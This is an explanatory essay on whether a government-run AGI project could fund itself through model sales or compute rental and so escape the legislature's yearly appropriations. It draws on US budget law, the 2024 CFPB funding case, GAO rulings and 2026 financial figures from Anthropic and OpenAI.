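# Whether a state AGI project could fund itself beyond the reach of the legislature

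## How legislatures use money to control public bodies

A state AGI project is a body, owned or controlled by a government, that builds and runs the most capable general AI systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. The United States has no such project, and private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build its leading models. Unlike most public bodies, a state AGI project would have a product that many people and firms already pay for. It could sell access to its models or rent out its computing power, and spend the income on its own work. This is usually called self-financing, which means that a public body funds itself through sales, fees or borrowing, without a yearly grant from the legislature.

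Granting money each year is one of the main ways a legislature controls the executive. Whether an AGI project could escape this control depends partly on whether its income would cover its costs and partly on who may legally keep that income.

### The yearly vote

An appropriation is a law that permits officials to spend public money for a stated purpose, usually for one year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* describes it as a statutory provision that provides "budget authority". The US Constitution lets no money leave the Treasury without an appropriation, and this rule binds the president too. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* summarises the Supreme Court's cases as holding that executive officials may not use their constitutional or statutory powers to force a payment that Congress has not approved.

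An agency needs both legal power and money to act. The law professor Zachary Price explains in *Why the Court's CFPB Decision Is Correct and Important* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) that a regulator with full legal power to enforce a statute still cannot enforce it without funds to pay anyone. Congress strengthens its control by limiting how much money it grants and for how long.

Congress's control over an agency comes mostly from the time limit on the agency's funding. If Congress wants to forbid something the agency is doing, both chambers have to agree on the wording of a new law, and the president, who may well like the activity, can veto it. But if the agency's money runs out on September 30, Congress can stop the activity by not renewing the funding. More often it renews with conditions, and most of its control probably involves no refusal at all. An agency head who must come back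 every year has good reason to answer questions, hand over documents and quietly drop the projects that committee chairs hate.

English kings had hereditary revenues, and Parliament had little say in how they spent them. For anything larger, they needed Parliament's consent to a tax. Charles I dissolved Parliament in 1629 and set out to rule without it. In 1634 he revived ship money, an old wartime levy under which coastal towns supplied ships or the cash to fit them out. A year later he extended it to inland counties, in peacetime and on his own authority. John Hampden, a landowner, refused to pay, and in 1638 the judges found for the king by seven to five. The scheme worked until Charles fought the Scots and could not pay for an army. In 1640 he had to summon Parliament, which outlawed the levy the following year. The 1689 Bill of Rights, which the Heritage Foundation quotes in its essay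 on the appropriations power, extended the ban to all money raised for the Crown "by pretence of prerogative" without Parliament's grant.

An AGI project's sales resemble the king's hereditary revenues more closely than they resemble ship money, the more famous case. Ship money was a compulsory tax under another name. Customers buy access to a model willingly, so a rule against taxing without consent does not cover that income. Parliament had to deal with the hereditary revenues separately, and it eventually took them away.

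### What standing authority changes

Congress sometimes chooses to give up the yearly vote by granting standing authority. This is a law that lets a body keep and spend its receipts, or draw on some other fixed source, every year until Congress changes the law. The National Constitution Center notes that interest on the national debt has had a permanent appropriation, with no ceiling on the amount, since 1847. Social Security has a permanent one too. According to the Center, Congress checks such entitlement programmes, if at all, when it creates them and when later Congresses reset the rates.

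The leading case concerns the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis to regulate consumer lending. The bureau draws its money from the earnings of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its director decides how much is "reasonably necessary", up to a cap that rises with inflation. Trade associations for payday lenders and similar businesses sued, and a federal appeals court agreed that the arrangement was unconstitutional. The court reasoned that both chambers of Congress must periodically agree on an agency's funding, so that either can block the money by doing nothing.

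The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2024 by seven votes to two. The summary in Justia's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024) says that a valid appropriation is a law that authorises spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes, and that it needs no end date. The First Congress let the Customs Service and the Post Office fund themselves indefinitely from the money they collected. The Constitution sets a time limit, of two years, only on appropriations for armies, which might constrain an AGI project inside the army but would not constrain a civilian one. The associations had warned that, on this reading, Congress could fund every civilian agency this way and leave no meaningful fiscal check on the executive. The Court replied that the clause requires only a law identifying the source of the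 money and its purpose. Congress could therefore give a civilian AGI project the same kind of indefinite funding.

The associations lost on the constitutional point, but their account of the mechanics is accurate, and the stakes are clear from the numbers. For example, the president might support a project that much of Congress has turned against.

Annual funding stops unless Congress renews it. If all 435 members of the House vote, 218 of them can end the project's funding by voting no, even if every senator and the president want it to continue. Under standing authority, funding continues unless opponents pass a repeal through both chambers. If the president vetoes the repeal, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. A president and 34 senators can therefore keep the project funded even if the whole House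 and the other 66 senators vote to end it.

Congress needs two-thirds majorities to repeal standing funding authority only while the president wants the funding to continue. If the president would sign the repeal, ordinary majorities are enough. Much of the power Congress loses through standing authority therefore goes to the president rather than to the project. Congress can wait for the next presidential election, but that could take up to four years, which is a long time for a technology that changes by the month.

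The Constitutional Accountability Center, which defends these arrangements, argues in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* that Congress exercises its power of the purse, rather than surrendering it, when it grants an agency dedicated funding. This is right about the Congress that passes the law but applies less well to later ones, which inherit the arrangement and need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to end it if the president vetoes the repeal.

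Annual funding is also a weaker control in practice than the 218-vote threshold suggests. Congress funds agencies through twelve regular spending bills, often combined, and each pays for much more than the agency in dispute. If the House removes a project's money and the Senate insists on keeping it, everything else in the bill is delayed too. In the autumn of 2025, a dispute over health insurance subsidies closed much of the federal government for 43 days. A chamber might not be willing to go through a shutdown like that over one AGI project.

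Agencies have found ways to make it hard for legislatures to refuse them money. Price writes in The Regulatory Review that for at least the first 150 years of US history, agencies spent their budgets early and counted on Congress to cover the shortfall. In 1806 Representative John Randolph compared such officials to "a saucy boy who knows that his grandfather will gratify him". An AGI project halfway through an expensive training run, with other agencies already relying on its models, would be well placed to try the same thing.

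### Independent of whom

At least four parties can have power over a public body, and the body's own revenue affects the power of each differently. The legislature votes on its appropriations, the executive appoints and dismisses the people in charge, lenders can attach conditions to their loans, and customers can buy elsewhere. A body that no longer needs the yearly vote, which people tend to call "independent", depends less on the legislature but, if anything, more on the lenders and customers who fund it instead.

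Funding an agency outside appropriations need not weaken the executive's control over it. Congress put the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) beyond the reach of its own appropriations committees, but the bureau's director decides how much money to draw from the Federal Reserve, so the president, who chooses the director, has a good deal of say over the budget. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment.

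A public AI project that relied on sales would lose revenue whenever a release was delayed or restricted. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), the White House asked OpenAI in mid-2026 to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, at a time when safety and security reviews were slowing releases across the industry. Lenders to a public project would want steady income and might well press it to release its models. A project funded by a yearly grant could delay a release and still pay its staff.

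Capture is control of a public body by a narrow interest, such as a ruler, its own managers, its lenders or its customers. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to an outside body that can impose consequences. The CFPB shows how a single measure can reduce both accountability and the risk of capture. Congress feared that rich financial firms would use the annual appropriations process to weaken their regulator, so it took the bureau out of that process. This closed one route to capture, but it also removed the occasion on which elected members could make the bureau answer for its conduct. Price thinks the Court decided the case correctly but says Congress's choice "may have been foolish" given how broad the bureau's powers are.

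The public lost little from that bargain if mostly lobbyists were using the yearly vote, but a lot if it was mostly members with honest complaints. Even without outside pressure, managers who answer to nobody can capture a public body and run it for their own benefit. We therefore need to judge a self-financing AGI project both on whether its revenue protects it from narrow interests and on whether anyone outside can still call it to account, since it could pass the first test and fail the second.

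### Department, corporation, authority or fund

Much of a legislature's financial control over a public body depends on the body's legal form. The simplest form, a department or an office within one, under a cabinet secretary, leaves Congress with the most control. It is funded by appropriations, and its earnings go to the Treasury by default.

A government corporation is a separate legal person that Congress charters, usually to sell something. The charter determines whether the corporation may keep its receipts and borrow against them. The best-known example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, which sells electricity. A public authority, in the sense common among US states and cities, is a public corporation with its own board that builds or runs facilities, such as toll bridges and ports, and charges for their use. For AI, the natural facility would be a data centre, and the authority would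 rent out its computing power.

The remaining possibility, and the subject of most of the 2026 debate, is a fund that holds shares in companies other people run. A government can own part of a company, control it or receive its income without doing all three, and recent US deals show nearly every combination. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists several. The government put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel for a stake of about 10%, but took no seat on the board. As a condition of Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, it received a "golden share", a special share that can carry a veto over major decisions without a large holding. It reportedly obtained a share of revenue, but no ownership, from the chip designers Nvidia and AMD in exchange for permission to export.

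A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would not decide what OpenAI trains or whom it sells to. It would also receive little money, because shareholders get cash only when the company pays dividends or when they sell their shares. The stake would not provide the staff, chips and electricity needed to build and run models, or someone to set priorities.

### The 2026 argument over public stakes

OpenAI did much to start the conversation in April 2026, when it published a policy paper proposing a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a financial stake in AI-driven growth. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger measure, a one-time 50% tax on the top AI companies, payable in stock. His bill, S. 4825, would put the shares in a fund that pays out to the public and would give the government voting rights and seats on company boards. President Trump took up the milder version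 within days. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, referring to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The Miami Herald noted that month that nobody had explained how the government would acquire the shares or how many it would get.

On July 2, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was in early talks to hand over a 5% stake in itself. At the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round, that stake would be worth $42.6 billion. Under the wider plan, as described by NBC Palm Springs, leading AI companies would each put 5% of their equity into one government fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. An arrangement of that size would probably need an act of Congress.

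In an interview published on October 1, Trump said he would not nationalise the leading labs, but when asked about taking shares he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in that company. In late October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for outright public ownership, arguing that oligarchs should not control a technology comparable to a weapon of mass destruction (Ackerman (2026), *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*). Of all these proposals, only Ackerman's would clearly produce a state AGI project. Sanders's bill, with half the stock and seats on the boards, would do so only in part. The Alaska-style fund would leave the companies in charge and send the money to households.

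In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer calls full state ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes "soft" nationalisation, and argues that both rest on the mistaken belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. In such markets, firms find out which ideas work by trying them. Thierer argues that once the state is a co-owner, officials have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches to develop, and that competition and free speech suffer. Thierer prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, also warned against stakes, in part because of what a Democratic administration might do with them.

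The argument about officials picking winners is hard to apply to a small holding without votes, since owning 2% of a company does not let anyone choose its research programme. Another objection, which applies to a holding of any size, is that it gives the government a financial reason to help a company grow when the government is also supposed to police it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) puts the value of 2% of a $3 trillion company at $60 billion.

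Thierer's case is strongest against a project the state runs itself, because officials would then actually choose what to build. Self-financing partly answers this objection, since a project that needs paying customers faces a kind of market test and has to drop what nobody will buy. But the test works only if customers are free to go elsewhere, and a government that owns one AI developer and regulates all the others can make that difficult.

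## Whether sales of model access could cover the costs

An AI developer spends money on making models and on running them for customers. Making them takes researchers and a great deal of computing power, or compute, for experiments and for training, the long calculation that produces a model. Running them takes more compute, because every answer uses some time on expensive chips. Sales can pay for all of this when:

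gross margin × revenue ≥ research and training costs + cost of capital

Revenue is what customers pay, and gross margin is the share of it left after the cost of serving them. If a customer pays $100 for answers that cost $15 in chips and electricity, the margin is 85%. Research and training costs are what the developer spends on new models, and for simplicity they can include overheads such as sales staff and lawyers. The cost of capital is the return investors and lenders want for providing money before sales come in.

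Research costs about the same whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a developer with a healthy margin can break even by selling more access, though growth doesn't help if the margin is zero.

Anthropic's revenue fell far short of its costs in 2025 but nearly covered them in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates from press reports that the company had $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025 and a gross margin of 40%, which left $1.8 billion to cover $4.1 billion of training costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That is a margin of about 85%. *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, by Palazzolo, gives the same figure. The remaining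 $13.9 billion did not quite cover the company's other costs, which were $14.6 billion.

The 85% may be slightly too high. Anthropic sells partly through cloud companies. When a customer pays one of them $100 for Anthropic's service, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). If Anthropic counts that cut as a selling cost, its real margin on those sales is lower.

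### Where Anthropic's $23.3 billion loss came from

On November 2, 2026, before listing its shares on the stock market that month, Anthropic amended its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to add its accounts for July to September. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that revenue rose to $16.96 billion from $11.56 billion the quarter before, while an operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion.

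*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending for the quarter at nearly $10 billion. That is well below revenue, although the net loss alone might suggest that Anthropic spends more than two dollars for every dollar it earns.

Most of the loss comes from Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans from investors that turn into shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the shares the noteholders will receive, and accounting rules make the company record the increase as an expense, although it pays no cash. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts such charges at $94 billion for the first nine months of the year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $72.4 billion for the first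 six, which leaves about $21.6 billion for the third quarter.

| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | about −10 |
| Matching of employees' donations (non-cash) | −2.0 |
| Pay, selling costs and other operating costs | about −5.5 |
| **Operating loss** | **−0.6** |
| Rise in the value of notes and similar instruments (non-cash) | about −21.6 |
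| Other items | about −1.1 |
| **Net loss** | **−23.3** |

The rows for other costs are simply what remains after subtracting the published figures, and rounding explains the small gaps.

Anthropic attributes the operating loss mainly to the donation matching and to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year contracts. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and demand was higher than it expected, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). A state project that needed official approval for each large purchase might well book too little capacity more often.

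A state project would have no convertible notes, and presumably no donation matching. Adding back only the donations turns Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter into a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. The adjusted operating profit that Anthropic often quotes, $2.5 billion, also leaves out share-based pay, which implies that such pay came to about $1.1 billion. A government body has no shares to offer, so it would have to pay that amount in cash or lose researchers to companies that do. A state project with Anthropic's customers and costs would thus have roughly paid its own way that quarter, with a modest amount left over for its lenders.

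Anthropic's future bills would be harder to meet. It has committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that falls due within a year and about $448 billion by the end of 2030, according to the DoNews report *Anthropic 第三季度营收 170 亿美元，同比暴涨 11 倍* (杨, 2026). *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside that total. Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, about as much as the payments due within a year. From then until the end of 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year.

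Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. By June they had signed up for only about $10.8 billion of future business, according to Kahn, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A state project that made commitments like Anthropic's and then lost its customers would have to ask the legislature to rescue it.

### OpenAI's larger gap

OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. According to Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, its revenue grew almost 50% between the second and third quarters, to $10 billion, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Its costs therefore rose by $4.1 billion, to about $20.9 billion, while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion.

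If OpenAI had Anthropic's 85% margin, serving customers would account for $1.5 billion of its quarterly costs and everything else for $19.4 billion. It would then need about $23 billion of revenue a quarter to break even, more than twice what it has. An 85% margin is probably generous, since OpenAI serves many people who use ChatGPT for free.

OpenAI's revenue is hard to compare with Anthropic's because OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. According to Mills, OpenAI's revenue in September was running at $50 billion a year by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's. The choice of method doesn't change the loss in dollars, though, because the partners keep their cut either way.

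OpenAI's spending is falling relative to its revenue. In 2025 the company spent $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on leaked accounts. That is $2.60 spent for every dollar of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 the ratio was about $2.10 to the dollar, but this figure is adjusted and probably leaves out some costs.

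Compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to You. Revenue has kept up so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Its annual rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) calculates that Anthropic earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, including training, in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The figure fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter because compute spending grew by roughly 80% and revenue by 47%. That is only one quarter, and expensive short-term compute rentals explain some of the drop, but it shows how quickly a developer can go from a small profit to a small loss.

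### The building phase and the mature phase

A developer can make money on every model and still run short of cash. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and earns $20 billion the next year, after the cost of serving customers. That model is an excellent investment on its own, but if the developer spends $30 billion that same year training a successor, it ends the year $10 billion short and needs outside money to cover the gap. If costs and earnings both triple the following year, the successor makes a $30 billion profit, but the developer needs another $30 billion from outside to train the next model.

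Both companies are still in this building phase. OpenAI has raised around $180 billion from investors (Wheatley, *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, 2026). Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its stock market listing, which brought in another $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

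Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says that Anthropic still has $131 billion of that first $141 billion and has spent very little money. This is true of Anthropic's own cash, but it understates how much capital the business uses. Anthropic rents most of its compute, so Google, Amazon and others pay to build the data centres and recover the money through the rent. Anthropic's compute bill therefore includes part of the cost of capital. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026. A state project could also rent compute and pay private investors' returns through the rent, or it could build its own data centres and find the money itself.

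In a mature phase, research spending levels off while customers keep paying. If the developer in the example held its training budget at $30 billion as its earnings reached $60 billion, it would have a surplus of $30 billion a year. A surplus is what a body has left after running costs, debt service and approved investment. A project in this position could do without the legislature's money, and might have a lot of money that nobody had voted on.

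No leading developer has yet covered all its costs by selling access to its models. Anthropic's 8% operating margin in the second quarter suggests that this could be possible, because the company earned it while paying to develop much larger future models. If Anthropic had stopped developing new models, it would have made a great deal of money for a while, but then probably lost its customers to competitors that continued to develop theirs.

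### How much customers might pay

The case for enormous revenue rests on the size of the market. Anthropic points to the more than $40 trillion of economic value that knowledge workers generate each year. Lorica correctly objects that this is not the same as the revenue available to AI companies. Still, if AI did a tenth of that work at a quarter of the price, its sellers would take in $1 trillion a year. Firms could pay for AGI with money they now spend on wages, which is usually far more than the technology budget that covers ordinary software.

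Growth on this scale would need more than the gradual spread of today's products. You and Bye suggest that growth accelerated in 2026 because coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became good enough to rely on. Systems that could run large projects, or do most office work, might set off another acceleration. You and Bye rightly don't think it reasonable to forecast that revenue will keep tripling every year, which would bring it to the size of today's world economy in about six years. But much slower growth could still produce more revenue than any company has today. They also argue that if the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if models stop improving then.

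Falling prices have not stopped this growth. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, even though price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI cut prices aggressively and had its best quarter.

Even if nearly all of this is true, competition could prevent a large profit. Suppose a model saves a firm $1,000. A single seller could charge almost $1,000 for it. If several sellers have equally good models, they will undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running the model. The firm then keeps most of the savings, and the sellers have little left to pay for training. The AI industry could take in trillions of dollars and still fail the break-even condition, because its gross margin would be close to zero.

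Some competing models are open-weight, which means anyone with suitable chips can download them for free and run them. *The Epoch Brief* reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. A developer's newest model therefore has no free equivalent for about four months. To recover a $10 billion development cost in that time at an 85% margin, the developer would need sales of $2.9 billion a month. If the lead shrank to two months, it would need $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than Anthropic earned from all its products in the third quarter.

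Pessimists about margins have been wrong so far. Anthropic's margin rose from about 40% to about 85% while open-weight models were close behind in capability. Customers don't switch suppliers as soon as an equivalent appears, and in some work a small difference in quality is worth a lot. But compute has also been scarce, and a rival short of chips can't take on many new customers, however low its prices. Margins might be much lower once the data centres now under construction open.

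Some of the profit may also go to whoever owns the chips. In October 2026, SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, thanks to its AI business (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Anthropic, one of its customers, pays it $1.25 billion a month.

Competition also makes it harder to reach the mature phase with a good margin. While models are improving quickly, the leader has a better product but spends the revenue on staying ahead. When progress slows, research gets cheaper, but the followers catch up. A private company can hope that customer loyalty or size will protect it, while a government can forbid the followers to compete.

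### What would be different for a state project

Suppose the law allowed only one project to sell advanced AI, and it took over all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers. On third-quarter figures, it would have $27 billion of revenue and, at an 85% margin, about $23 billion left after the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's other costs were about $15 billion and OpenAI's about $19 billion. A single project would need only one research programme, so it might have between $3.5 billion and $8 billion left each quarter before the cost of capital, whereas the two companies together lost money in the third quarter. The project could also raise prices. These estimates are generous, since the margin on OpenAI's customers is probably lower and some selling costs grow with sales.

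A state monopoly on model access would be hard to enforce. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and foreign developers would keep selling to foreign customers. The project's income would also be harder to distinguish from a tax, since firms that need AI to stay in business could buy it only from the state. Charles I raised money similarly in the 1630s, from a monopoly on soap.

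Without a monopoly, the project would have to match its rivals on research spending and price. Its main advantage would be cheap borrowing. If investors in an AI company want a 15% return and the government can borrow at 4.5%, $100 billion of capital costs the company $15 billion a year and the government $4.5 billion. The government's saving of $10.5 billion a year is substantial, but small beside the nearly $40 billion a year that Anthropic now spends on compute. Much of the saving exists because taxpayers, unlike ordinary shareholders, have to cover the losses if the project fails.

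Debt can also strain a project's cash more than shares do, even when the debt is cheaper. Shareholders in a growing company will often go years without cash payments and accept a higher share price instead. Lenders expect interest on fixed dates, even while the project is being built and has no cash to spare. The government could let the project borrow more to pay the interest, but Congress can limit a public body's debt, as it does for the Tennessee Valley Authority.

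A state project might also have more reasons than a company to delay a release. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $5.7 billion a month. If a safety delay drove away a fifth of those sales, the company would lose nearly $1 billion a month that it could have spent on research, and it would still owe the rent on its compute. A monopolist would lose much less because its customers would have to wait, which is one of the better arguments for a monopoly.

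A government might also want to keep its best models for its own use, for example because they are good at breaking into computer systems. If it sold only models more than four months old, it would be selling roughly what open-weight developers give away. Some customers would still pay for reliability and support, but probably not enough to fund the next training run. A project that withheld its best models would therefore struggle to fund itself through sales unless the law protected it from competition.

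Renting out compute would avoid part of this problem, because a landlord doesn't need the best model. The contract between SpaceX and Anthropic is worth $15 billion a year and runs until May 2029, according to inter.capital, an investment research site. Either side can end it with 90 days' notice. That would suit a government that might want its chips back in an emergency, but it would also let the tenant leave. Chips also wear out or become outdated quickly. A project that spent $40 billion on chips with a useful life of five years would need $8 billion a year just to replace them, before it paid for electricity, staff or interest. Rent is good income while compute is scarce, but if the building boom ends in a glut, the project will lose its tenants and still owe its debt. It also can't use chips for its own research while they are rented out.

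### Sales to government departments

A state project's first large customers would probably be within the government. Defence, intelligence and tax agencies have plenty of work for AI, and the president could press them to buy it from the project. These payments would look like any other sale in the project's accounts, but the agencies would be paying with money Congress had appropriated.

Suppose the project sells $20 billion of access a year, $12 billion of it to federal departments. Congress approved that $12 billion as part of the departments' budgets, even if it never voted on the project's own budget. In the next spending bills, it could prohibit departments from using their money to buy from the project. At an 85% margin, the remaining $8 billion of private sales would leave the project $6.8 billion for research instead of $17 billion. Some of the private sales might depend on Congress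 too, because a defence contractor that buys access to a model can often pass the cost on to the government.

Sales to departments would nevertheless weaken Congress's control in practice. Members can find, debate and cut a single appropriation for the project. They might not know the total spent by forty agencies, because those purchases are spread across most of the federal budget, often inside larger sums for information technology. Each agency would also defend a supplier that its staff used every day. A president could therefore fund much of the project without a vote on it by telling departments to buy more.

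The project would depend most on sales of model access in its early years, when private customers would already have suppliers they trusted and the project would also need outside capital to build data centres and train its first models. Congress could set conditions on this start-up money before the project had any income. If Congress waited until the project made a surplus, it would lose that leverage, because the project would no longer need its money.

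## What US law lets an agency do with money it earns

Suppose an AI project is an ordinary office inside a federal department. A customer pays it one dollar for access to a model, and answering the customer's questions costs 15 cents in chips and electricity. A company could spend the other 85 cents on research, but the project has to hand over the whole dollar to the Treasury.

The miscellaneous receipts rule, section 3302(b) of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, requires any official "receiving money for the Government from any source" to deposit it in the Treasury promptly and "without deduction for any charge or claim". Under the Appropriations Clause of the Constitution, the money then stays in the Treasury until Congress passes a law to spend it.

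The project can't deduct anything, so it has to pay the 15 cents out of its own appropriation. If it sold $1 billion of access, it would use up $150 million of its budget and receive nothing, so a sensible manager would sell as little as possible.

### Why an agency cannot top up its own budget

If an agency adds outside money to its appropriation without legal permission, that is called augmentation. For example, if Congress gives the project $500 million for the year and the project also spends $100 million from sales without permission, it spends $100 million more than Congress approved.

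The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend or commit more than Congress has appropriated. It is the only federal spending law with both civil and criminal penalties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, publishes the standard manual on these rules. Its chapter *Availability of Appropriations* calls the ban on augmentation "a crucial complement" to the act, because without the ban an agency could raise its spending limit by finding money elsewhere.

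Prosecutors appear never to have used the criminal penalties, and officials have sometimes ignored the rules altogether. Members of Ronald Reagan's White House staff, for example, diverted the proceeds from secretly selling arms to Iran. Most agencies comply, though, partly because their managers have to face the same congressional committees again within a year.

### Copying fees, research data and conference tickets

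The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, rules on what agencies may do with particular receipts. The Justice Department doesn't regard these rulings as binding on the executive branch, but agencies usually follow them.

The rulings are strict even about small sums. In 2004 the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wanted to keep what it charged litigants for photocopying. It pointed to its own fund, which held the yearly fees it collected from the two companies, and to a statute that let its director take any action he or she thought necessary for enforcement. GAO rejected the argument in *Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight* (2004), because a broad grant of power is not enough to override the miscellaneous receipts rule. The statute allowed the regulator to copy documents, but no statute directed the copying fees into the fund, so they belonged to the Treasury.

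The same decision mentions a 1969 case that is closer to selling model access. The Department of Agriculture charged for data from its research information system. It had legal authority to sell copies of library materials and keep the proceeds, but the data was not part of the library, so the department had to give up the money. Congress would therefore have to word a law for an AI project carefully, because one that let the project keep the rent from its data centres would probably not let it keep income from selling access to models.

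An agency can't avoid the rule by having someone else collect the money. In 2005 GAO told the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, that neither it nor its contractor could charge for a conference and use the fees to cover the costs. GAO's *Contractors Collecting Fees at Agency-Hosted Conferences* (2006) upheld that decision, even though agencies had been using contractors this way for years. A contractor that collects fees on an agency's behalf is receiving money for the government and has to turn it over. Federal courts have taken the same view. In 1984, for example, an appeals court stopped the Federal Aviation Administration from holding airlines' payments for new airport shuttle buses in a trust fund.

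An AI project therefore couldn't have a cloud company sell access for it and hold the money to pay the project's computing bills. GAO did leave open whether a "no cost" contract might be lawful. Under one version, the government would let a company use its model for free, and the company would sell access on its own account and keep the money, so the project would earn nothing. If the company gave the project free computing in return, that would look a lot like augmentation.

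The rule does not apply to money that belongs to someone else. According to GAO's *Revolving Funds*, the Comptroller General decided in 1964 that a college working on a State Department grant could sell publications and use the income to print more, since the grant didn't forbid it. A university laboratory that built a model with a federal grant could presumably use income from the model in the same way. But it would need government money to start, and it would be less of a state project the more freely it ran its own business.

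### Permission to charge and permission to keep

Congress can change the default, and it has done so in several ways. An agency needs a statute even to charge the public a fee. Some agencies have their own fee statutes, and the rest can use a general one that Congress passed for the 1952 budget year. Fees under the general law must reflect either the government's costs or the value of what the customer gets (Saturno 2022, *Congressional Rules and Practices Concerning User Fees and Other Nonrevenue Collections*). Congress said in that law that government services should be "self-sustaining to the full extent possible", but the fees still go to the Treasury's general fund, so they benefit the taxpayer rather than the agency.

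High prices could cause a separate problem, because Saturno notes that the House may treat a charge as a tax if it could raise more than the service costs. A bill to authorise the charge would then have to start in the House and go through the committee that writes tax laws. Ordinary sales probably wouldn't count as taxes, since customers buy voluntarily and get something worth the price. But the House might see a tax if a state monopoly charged $1 for 15 cents' worth of computing.

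Congress can also reserve fees for the agency that earned them but require a later appropriation before the agency can spend them. For example, the two companies paid their fees into the mortgage regulator's fund, and Congress decided each year how much the regulator could take out, which was $39.9 million in 2004. The Food and Drug Administration's fees for reviewing prescription drugs work the same way, according to GAO's *Federal Fees, Fines, and Penalties* (2016). Such an agency depends on both its customers and Congress, because it can't spend more than it collects or more than Congress releases.

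Other laws let the agency spend the money without another vote in Congress. National parks, for example, keep many of their entrance fees. Congress often creates a special Treasury account that reserves such income for one programme, but the wording of the statute determines whether the agency can draw on the account freely or has to wait for an appropriation.

Federal budget totals usually count fees as negative spending. A project that earned as much in fees as it spent would add nothing to total spending, even if both figures rose from $10 billion to $50 billion. The detailed accounts show the full amounts, but a member of Congress looking for large increases in spending could easily miss the project.

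### Revolving funds

A revolving fund would suit an AI project best. The agency pays its receipts into the fund and spends from it year after year. An agency can't create one without a statute, which, according to GAO, must specify which receipts may go into the fund, state what the agency may spend them on, and allow it to spend them without a yearly time limit.

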